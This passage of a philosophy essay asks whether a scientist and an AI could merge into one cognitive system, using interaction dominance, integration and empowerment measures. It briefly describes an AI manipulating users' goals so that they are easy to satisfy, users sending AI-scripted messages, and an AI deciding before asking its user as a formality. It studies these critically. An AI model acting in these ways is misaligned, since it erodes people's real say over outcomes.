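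It is less clear that α detects interaction dominance. In *The Over-Extended Mind?*, Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018) accept that pink noise is a sign of it but acknowledge that cognitive scientists dispute this. Pink noise also occurs in physical and economic systems. A hand might simply move differently when a task gets harder, and people might count more slowly because they are distracted. Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) have since applied related methods to 19 people judging whether they could fit through gaps by sight, by feeling with a rod, or by using a device that vibrates according to distance.

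Even if the interpretation is right, two people carrying a sofa downstairs might form an interaction-dominant system until one of them stumbled. The scientist wouldn't form one with her AI in either version, because they exchange too little. Twenty yes-or-no answers are too few to calculate α. By this criterion, a teenager playing a video game is more closely merged with the mouse than the scientist is with a superior AI.

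### Systems that last

Rupert, who objected that extended cognition could produce huge numbers of short-lived systems, proposed an alternative in his 2009 book *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*. He identifies a thinker with a lasting, integrated set of abilities. A person's eyesight, memory and command of language work together on most of what she does, for decades. We can measure how integrated two abilities are by how likely one is to contribute to a task when the other does.

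Suppose the scientist's memory contributes to a thousand tasks this year and the AI contributes to 900 of them. The AI would then be about as well integrated with her memory as her eyesight is. But if the same AI model works on ten million tasks for other people, she contributes to fewer than one in ten thousand of its tasks. So the two form one system if we count her tasks, but not if we count the model's. The two proportions would be much closer if, instead of the whole model's tasks, we counted only those of the entity that Chalmers says people talk to, which exists only within their conversations.

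This criterion works well for ordinary conversation, because the friend who helps plan a holiday isn't there for most of what the woman does. It works less well for business partners who have done everything together for forty years. It also implies that a new ability isn't part of anyone's mind until they have used it widely, so a man who regained his sight yesterday would not yet be seeing with his own mind.

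| Criterion | Two halves of a normal brain | Two people talking | Which way a merger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | One | One, if their talk is a single activity | Depends on whose activity one starts with |
| Interaction dominance | Probably one | One while they are closely coordinated | No answer |
| Lasting integration | One | Two, unless they do nearly everything together | Only a hint, when the figures are lopsided |

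### How much a person could change

None of these criteria measures how much difference the scientist makes. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, called empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces it with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no wine to open, because a corkscrew increases what they could do.

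Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the agent's action or series of actions, and *S*′ is what the agent observes afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S*′, meaning the number of bits of information the observation provides about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

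If each of the 1,048,576 patterns of answers led to a different electrolyte, and the scientist could tell all of them apart, her empowerment would be 20 bits. If her answers could lead to only four electrolytes, it would be 2 bits. If the AI would find the same electrolyte whatever she replied, her empowerment would be zero, even though she had sent 20 answers.

Errors also reduce empowerment. The uncertainty about whether an event with probability *p* happens is *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. If an implant misread one answer in ten at random, each answer could carry at most 1 − *h*(0.1), or 0.53 bits, and the whole session about 10.6 bits.

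Because of the maximum in the formula, empowerment depends on what an agent could do rather than what it does, a distinction that *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses. A scientist who says yes to everything without thinking may therefore have as much empowerment as one who considers every question carefully.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to people who use AI. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to write only as much code as it could confidently predict, and then let the programmer take over. The aim was for it to write the routine parts and stop when there was a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions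 31 per cent more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several agents acting at once. How much the scientist can change depends on what the AI does with her answers, so measuring her influence requires holding the AI's behaviour fixed. An assistant's help for its user can also reduce a bystander's empowerment, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. In the scientist's laboratory, the bystander might be the technician who has to work with the electrolyte.

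A person can also have high empowerment without being able to get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could respond to a person with four possible goals. In the first, she controls seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment over three steps but no chance of reaching any goal. In the second, the switches do nothing but she can always reach whichever goal she has, and her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first response.

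Measuring how much the results reveal about a person's goals doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose she has one of two equally likely goals. One AI achieves her goal 90 per cent of the time, and a second AI achieves the other goal 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, both fail in a way that reveals nothing about what she wanted. Someone who knew how each AI worked would learn 0.9 bits about her goal from the results of either one, even though the second AI never achieves it.

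Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring real systems by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If there are four equally likely goals and each session achieves exactly one, the chance rate is 25 per cent. If people get the one they wanted 90 per cent of the time, the results must carry at least 1.37 of the 2 bits needed to identify their goals. The measure takes people's goals as given, though, so an AI that talked its users into wanting whatever was easiest to provide would score very well.

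*Who's in Charge?*, by contrast, examines what people do in practice, not what they could do. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. They could have typed anything, so they still had nearly all their empowerment, but they hardly used it. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

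### A predictable answer can still be decisive

A superior AI that has worked with the scientist for years may be able to predict her answers. If it predicts each one with 95 per cent accuracy, an answer resolves only *h*(0.95), or about 0.29 bits, of uncertainty on average, and all twenty resolve about 5.7 bits. At 99 per cent accuracy, the total falls to about 1.6 bits, and if the AI's mistakes are independent, it predicts all twenty answers correctly in about 82 per cent of sessions.

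How much information an answer supplies is different from how much depends on it, so she may contribute much even when her answers are easy to predict. Ellis and colleagues, by contrast, write that programmers have low empowerment while typing routine code because their actions are easy to predict. Suppose the AI is considering a cheap compound that gives off a poisonous gas in a fire, and asks the scientist whether she would accept it. It predicts with 99 per cent confidence that she will say no. It also asks whether the graphs in its report should be blue, and cannot predict her answer.

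| Question | Information in her answer | Chance of the poisonous compound if she says yes | Chance if she says no | Her influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept the poisonous compound? | 0.08 bits | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Should the graphs be blue? | 1 bit | 2% | 2% | None |

Her counterfactual influence is the chance of the outcome if someone sets her answer to yes, minus the chance if someone sets it to no. Her answer to the question about the gas has a very large influence, although it gives the AI almost no new information. Her answer about the graphs provides more than twelve times as much information but has no effect on the battery.

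Empowerment is a fairer way to assess the scientist's predictable answer than Ellis and colleagues' approach. If she were equally likely to say yes or no, her answer about the gas would carry about 0.83 bits of information to the outcome, close to the maximum of 1 bit. Because she nearly always says no, it carries only about 0.05 bits in practice. Researchers call this lower figure effective empowerment. It is the right figure for deciding which code a programmer would be glad not to type, but a poor measure of whether the scientist has a say in the outcome.

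One has to change her answers, not just observe them, to find out what influence she has. Suppose the AI predicts her answer about price, uses the prediction to choose a compound, and then asks her as a formality. If it predicts correctly 95 per cent of the time whichever answer she gives, it will have chosen the cheap compound in 95 per cent of the sessions in which she said yes and 5 per cent of those in which she said no. Judging by the records, she would seem to be in control, but her answers would have no influence because the AI chose before she gave them.

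A laboratory could discover this more easily with an AI than with a human colleague. It could copy the AI just before the scientist answered, give a yes to one copy and a no to the other, and compare the results over many trials. The laboratory would also need to change several answers at once. If she had given two answers that each ruled out the poisonous compound, changing only one would make no difference, and neither would seem to matter.

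### Testing versions A and B

These ideas suggest several practical tests. An experimenter could remove either party, replace the AI with another, make the two disagree, or change one party's aims and see whether the other's change to match. Nobody has carried out all of these tests, so the results below come either from arguments or from observations of related cases.

| Test | Version A | Version B |
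|---|---|---|
| Remove the AI | She does worse. Observed in people who wrote with a language model. | She may lose control and feel bereft. Observed with a seizure-predicting implant. |
| Remove the scientist | The AI can finish the chemistry but has no new information about her aims. Argued. | The same. Argued. |
| Replace the AI | The work continues if the new AI gets the records. Argued. | The same, perhaps after adjusting the implant. Argued. |
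| Make them disagree | She often gives way. Observed in puzzle experiments. | Unknown with an AI. The Hogan twins reportedly still argue. |
| Change her aims | The AI follows if it asks or she tells it. Argued. | The same, unless the implant reads more than her answers. Argued. |
| Change the AI's aims | Hers may follow. Partly observed in people who sent messages that Claude had scripted. | The same, and more easily if the implant writes to her brain. Argued. |

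The weakest test of merger is whether the user does worse when the AI is removed, since a client also does worse without her lawyer and the two haven't merged. Doing almost as well after the removal doesn't rule out a merger either. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and the child can still grow up as one person who walks and talks.

A replacement test has to allow for the fact that parts can be replaceable. A patient's new lens is part of her eye, and for a functionalist an artificial neuron that did the same job would be as good as the original. The test should therefore replace the scientist's AI with an equally capable one that has no history with her. If she can brief it in an afternoon and carry on, the old AI was probably an adviser. If half of her plans no longer make sense to her because the reasons for them were in the old AI,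 the two had at least begun to reason as one.

We can learn more from disagreements between the scientist and the AI if we look at how they end. Suppose an experimenter gives the AI evidence that a compound is toxic and gives the scientist evidence that it is safe. A single agent in Rovane's sense would weigh all the evidence together. In the puzzle experiments, people mostly adopted the AI's answer without weighing the evidence, so the end of the disagreement was no sign of a single agent. A further test, suggested by Dotov's experiment with a malfunctioning mouse, is how the scientist responds when the AI makes a mistake. She might start to examine the AI, as the players turned their attention to the mouse, or she might go back over the reasoning as though the mistake had been her own.

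The only way to test whether the person's aims shape the AI's in a merger, or the reverse, is to change one side's aims at a time and see whether the other's follow. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest that the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's could indicate how closely the two are coupled. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would be equally high whether the AI had learned a scientist's preferences or she had copied the AI's. The scientist might learn that price no longer matters because a sponsor will pay for everything. If the AI's search changes to match, her aims are shaping the AI's. The developer might instead retrain the AI to favour cheap compounds. If the scientist then starts to value cheapness without being given a reason, the AI's aims are shaping hers.

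*Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes offloading a task from uploading a function, which helps to explain how the lead could change. A person offloads a task when she puts a note on the door to remind herself to buy milk. A whole society uploads a function when it moves that function into people's surroundings, as it does by keeping its phone numbers in smartphones. The scientist offloads something when the AI keeps a record of how she ranks price and safety. If every laboratory left the ranking itself to AI, the job of deciding what makes a good battery would have moved entirely from people to AI.

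Following someone's aims still isn't enough for a merger, since a good secretary changes the travel plans when the boss changes her mind. A reasonable criterion would combine the tests and count two parties as merged to the extent that, over a long period, they treat their disagreements as inconsistencies in a single view, a change of aims on either side carries over to the other for reasons both accept, and neither could swap the other for an equally capable stranger without losing track of its own plans. The halves of a normal brain meet this standard, but two people having a conversation don't. A very close couple might come near it, which seems acceptable to anyone who agrees with Rovane that several human beings can be one agent. People who find that absurd will have to add another condition, perhaps about consciousness.

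Versions A and B do equally badly by this criterion, because the questions, answers and result are the same in both. The criterion depends on how long the two have worked together, how they handle disagreement and whose aims take priority, all of which a person could find out without knowing whether there was an implant. A more powerful implant could change some of the results. But if it wrote to the scientist's brain, it could also produce a false positive by removing her disagreements or giving her the AI's aims. To rule this out, the experimenter could use the same test of endorsement as at a terminal.

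### Whether a merged person could keep a say

In a merger of this kind, the scientist would keep a say over the electrolyte if her aims guided the work, even if the AI did nearly all the reasoning. But having a say includes being able to object, and it is harder to object to something you no longer notice. Meacham and Prado Casanova argue that interaction-dominant systems can make it hard to tell who is responsible for an action. If a man hits a passer-by with his walking stick, we know whom to blame, even if the stick has become a natural part of his movements. It may be much less clear whom to blame when the tool is software that makes decisions. They suggest that designers should sometimes build in a disruption to make the user aware of the tool again.

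A disruption like this needn't undo a merger, just as checking a memory doesn't make it someone else's. A merged agent could regularly ask which of its conclusions came from the AI and whether the human side would accept them on reflection. Asking takes time, which seems wasted if the AI predicts the scientist's answers with 99 per cent accuracy. If the agent stopped asking, 82 per cent of sessions would turn out the same. In the other 18 per cent, the scientist would have given at least one answer that the AI failed to predict, sometimes because she had changed her mind.
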